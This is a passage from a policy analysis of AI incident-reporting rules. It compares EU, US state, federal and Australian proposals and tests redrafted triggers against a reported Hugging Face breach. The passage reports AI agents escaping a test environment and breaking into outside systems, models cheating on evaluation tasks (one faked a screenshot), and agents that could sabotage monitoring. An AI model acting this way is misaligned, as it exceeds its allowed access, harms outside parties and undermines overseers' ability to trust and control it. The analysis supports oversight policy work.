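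Experts disagree about what the Office could do next. Soares reports that it can ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, told MLex that the Office can't restrict models from the European market and that fines are the most it can impose.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details by late November. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

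Where an incident has its effects could matter in later cases. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes health statistics, according to ABC News. The Australian government said the agent had accessed no personal information, and the prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose the incident. Article 3(49) doesn't say that the harm must happen in the EU, so a provider can't assume that an incident in Australia is exempt from EU reporting. If the AI Office wants reports only on incidents that affect Europe, it will have to explain how companies should treat an attack on a website used worldwide.

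## Since August 2026: proposals to change what must be reported

Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script*, an analysis for the think tank CEPA, that no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met the states' definition of a critical safety incident. They add that the main federal law on computer crime doesn't fill the gap, because it requires proof that the attacker intended the break-in. Companies therefore have a lot of discretion over reporting. After discovering that its agent had got into the Australian health statistics site, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox.

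Several proposals would reduce that discretion. Some would lower the amount of harm that triggers a report, some would extend the duty to models still in testing, and some would remove the need to connect the model to a harm. None appears to have become law by December 2026.

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

In its September brief, GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses. People learned of this year's incidents from researchers, government evaluators, hacked companies and the AI firms' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. GovAI concludes that those rules have important gaps.

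Arnold and Llerena would make at least model theft and loss of control reportable even if they cause no harm. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would do this nationally. It keeps most of the states' definition of catastrophic risk, including "materially contribute", but would require a report of any loss of control or unauthorised access to model weights. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, the bill has sponsors from both parties and is waiting in a House committee.

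The bill also adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the list of conduct. If a criminal has a model write malware and then directs the attack himself, the case could fall within the definition despite his supervision, which currently excludes it. The attack would still have to meet the same casualty or damage threshold.

Another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), dates from 25 June, three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Its near-miss clause applies when a serious incident was reasonably likely and only something unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it, such as luck or another person's actions. Suppose a man learns from a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, and police arrest him just before he releases it. The developer would have to report this, because its safeguards didn't stop him. If the chatbot's filter had blocked his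 request, the clause wouldn't apply.

This is a sensible way to limit the number of reports, since a filter working as intended isn't worth reporting. But the clause also excludes some warning signs. If three safeguards fail and the fourth catches the request, the developer has come close to a disaster but wouldn't have to report it as a near miss.

Legislators have also proposed lower casualty figures for a different purpose. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu would let the Homeland Security secretary shut down or slow a model after conduct that killed at least 10 people or did $100 million in economic damage. If it passed and the state laws stayed the same, the federal government could shut down a model over conduct that did too little harm to count as a catastrophe under California law.

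### What other industries learned from near misses

The most useful evidence is Wei and Heim's study of incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared how the systems work and drew lessons for AI, but didn't analyse whether the benefits of reporting exceed its costs.

Near misses greatly outnumber accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. By another estimate, near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. An authority that receives reports only of serious harm therefore misses most of the evidence.

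Aviation has the best-known system for reporting near misses. Aviation workers report to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Railway regulators set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

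Wei and Heim aren't sure that AI developers would behave like airlines. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Their models can cause harm in many industries at once, whereas an aviation incident is confined to aviation. Labour unions help run some of the aviation programmes, and the AI industry has almost no unions.

Most of these near-miss systems are voluntary, while GovAI and the AI Incident Reporting Act would make reporting mandatory. Aviation's record shows that an industry can learn from near misses, and the railways' record shows that companies may not volunteer to report them, but neither shows whether mandatory reporting works. Wei and Heim's review includes evidence on mandates, but it mainly concerns actual harm rather than near misses. One study found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced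 identity theft complaints by about 10%. Still, there are so few frontier developers that a voluntary system could miss a great deal if even two or three didn't take part.

There is more agreement that authorities shouldn't punish a company for reporting its own near miss. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports couldn't be used in lawsuits. GovAI recommends trying a "safe harbor", which would legally protect companies that report early and candidly.

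The AI Incident Reporting Act would go further. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and governments couldn't use its contents to regulate or penalise that developer. Governments could still use the report to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty. This should encourage candour, but an agency that learned from a report that a developer had been reckless would have to prove it from other sources.

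### Models that nobody has released

GovAI also wants reporting rules to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The state laws already apply to unreleased models, so in California this change would achieve little unless the legislature also lowered the harm threshold.

In August 2026, OpenAI called for stronger safeguards in SB 53, a California law it had lobbied against the year before, according to Fortune (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the suggested amendment, which would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

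The word "could" means the proposal would cover near misses, but it is narrow in other ways. It wouldn't cover an agent that sabotaged OpenAI's own monitoring, because no third party would be involved. It probably wouldn't cover the takeover of the German wiki either, because anyone could edit the site. The quoted sentence requires developers to monitor for such conduct but doesn't mention a duty to report it. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules that do include incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

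The setting matters more in the EU because of the AI Act's research exemption. The MEP Sergey Lagodinsky told MLex that the Commission should explain as soon as possible how it reads the exemption. He said the Act "would need to be updated" if the exemption covers models that escape from tests. He argues that the risk begins when the technology is available, which can be well before a public launch.

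The Commission has so far relied on interpreting the existing text and has promised to assess each case. Fischer and Presta point out that its guidance treating cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents isn't binding. An amendment would take longer but would also settle the question for developers that haven't signed the Code of Practice.

Some exemption is worth keeping because developers test models partly to make them misbehave, and a company that had to report every failure might test less. But this argument is much weaker once an agent attacks a real company. The EU could limit the exemption to incidents that stay inside the test environment.

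Australia may also regulate models before release. On 10 November, its government announced plans for rapid incident reporting and for security controls throughout development and deployment, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*. The plans followed a review of the OpenAI incident there. The review recommended considering mandatory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). That wording refers to what the AI did and doesn't require a particular harm.

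### Reporting what an event reveals

Arnold and Llerena's main proposal would change the question a developer has to answer. A developer often can't get the facts it needs to apply the states' deception category without an investigation, and they argue that reporting exists to produce such facts.

They would instead make reporting depend on how likely the information is to change what the government or the public understands about AI risk. Their candidates for reporting include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would still be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary.

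This would remove the need to prove that the AI contributed to the harm. After a gas attack, for example, a developer could report its chatbot's advice to the suspect without waiting for the police to establish whether he had used it.

Arnold and Llerena would keep most of these reports light. A company busy containing an incident could send a simple notice first and the details later. For many events, periodic reports would be enough. The narrower categories in today's laws could then trigger more demanding disclosures.

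The AI Incident Reporting Act would similarly require a developer to report capabilities that could materially speed up serious cyberattacks or give people the means to build weapons they otherwise couldn't, even if nobody had used those capabilities. The developer would have seven days to report from when it knew or reasonably believed that something reportable had occurred.

Reporting incidents in order to learn from them is only useful if someone can find out what happened. GovAI therefore recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. It would also require developers to plan fixes, with follow-up checks, and make sure other companies learn from the failure.

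The Hugging Face investigation illustrates the need for such powers. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Record-keeping also matters because, according to Wei and Heim, companies sometimes keep fewer documents for fear that opponents will use them in court.

### Objections to a wider duty

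California's emergency services office says that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This limit is reasonable because some incidents reveal nothing about AI, such as when a criminal steals an employee's password and copies the payroll, and American companies already face many other rules for reporting such breaches. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 requirements across 22 federal agencies.

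In the Hugging Face breach, though, the AI carried out the attack. A law could cover attacks by models and still exclude stolen payrolls.

The office can also say it is applying the law as the legislature wrote it. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. Governor Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated" as threats change. That explanation supports the original choice of threshold but weakens California's case for keeping it.

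Writing a clear definition is harder. In criticising a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares "critical safety incident" with the terms of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, a reportable incident still had no settled definition.

This criticism applies especially to the information-based trigger. Honest engineers could easily disagree about whether an event would change the public's understanding of risk, and a company that didn't want to report an event could always call it unsurprising. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers used unclear rules on safety defects to avoid handing over documents. Arnold and Llerena would give an agency narrow powers to refine the categories, which would help, but someone would still have to write clear rules.

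Even clear exceptions can cause problems. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from reporting, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the criminals had also taken the encryption key. After states closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite. Companies could similarly use an exemption for safety tests to avoid reporting, by labelling too much of their work as testing.

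The number of reports could also become unmanageable. Arnold and Llerena mention METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. One model, asked to update a web app, took a screenshot of a fake version. If a developer runs 100,000 such tasks a day and its agents cheat in 1% of them, a loose rule could produce 1,000 reports a day. Officials might learn something from the first few, but the rest would make more important reports harder to find. Combining reports would help. Arnold and Llerena also expect some kinds of event to become less worth reporting once people understand them.

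Confidentiality can affect safety as well as commercial interests. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, and a leaked report on such a flaw could help other attackers. But if a state office tells nobody, companies that use the same software can't protect themselves. Arnold and Llerena want clear confidentiality rules and powers to warn vulnerable companies and share information with other governments. They criticise some state laws for restricting how officials can share companies' assessments of internal use.

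Congress could avoid most of the burden by making reporting voluntary. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a bill to create a voluntary federal programme with common definitions and a national database. The programme could collect useful reports from outside researchers, but given the experience of the railways, it would be a weak substitute for requiring the largest developers to report.

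People also disagree about whether Congress or the states should write the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. If Congress passed the bill, California might no longer be able to fix its own reporting rules. A single national definition would be easier for companies to follow, but any mistake in it would apply in every state.

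### Two redrafted triggers

We can test these changes by rewriting each standard in its own style and applying it to the Hugging Face breach. Neither sentence below comes from a bill.

An EU-style version could read:

> A serious incident is an event in which an AI model or system, released or not, directly or indirectly leads to a listed harm, or might have done so in less fortunate circumstances.

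The words "released or not" would remove the dispute over the research exemption, provided the EU amended the exemption to match. The breach probably didn't cause any of the four listed harms, so whether it had to be reported would depend on the near-miss wording. The case for reporting it would be strong, because the agents might have exposed sensitive records on a large scale if Hugging Face had noticed them a week later, or if the servers they reached had held such records on many people.

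OpenAI could reply that its agents were looking for test answers, not personal records. One can imagine how almost any break-in might have led to a death. The medical device rules suggest a sensible limit, which is to consider only what could have happened if the agents had behaved the same way but had different luck. The breach would probably still qualify, but OpenAI would have room to argue otherwise.

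A state-style version could read:

> A critical safety incident is an event that gives a frontier developer reason to believe that one of its models, released or not, is more likely to materially contribute to a catastrophe than the developer's latest risk assessment indicated.

Here "catastrophe" covers the same casualties or damage, and the same kinds of conduct, as the present definition. "Materially contribute" remains, but it now describes what the model might do in future. OpenAI wouldn't have to establish how much damage its agents had done or whether they had meant to deceive anyone.

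The breach would very probably qualify. OpenAI had tried to keep the models off the internet, and about 700 agents then joined an attack on a real company. Even if OpenAI's assessment had rated the models as excellent hackers, the event showed that they would use this ability against an outsider without instructions, and that the test environment couldn't contain them. A developer with no assessment might claim that it had nothing to compare the event with, so the law would also need minimum requirements for assessments.

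| Trigger | Hugging Face breach | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| EU definition today | Doubtful | Whether any of the four harms occurred |
| EU-style redraft | Probably reportable | How much worse the luck may be |
| State laws today | Not reportable, according to California officials | Whether it showed deception and materially greater catastrophic risk |
| State-style redraft | Very probably reportable | What the last risk assessment covered |
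| FRONTIER Act | Probably reportable | Whether "loss of control" includes escape from a test |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably reportable | Whether the exception for evaluations applies |

The redrafts would still give different results in other cases. The EU-style version would require a report of the death that followed wrong advice about two medicines. The state-style version probably wouldn't, because one piece of bad medical advice provides little evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. Neither version would require a report of the model that faked a screenshot, unless the developer had relied on the model's honesty to control something much more dangerous.
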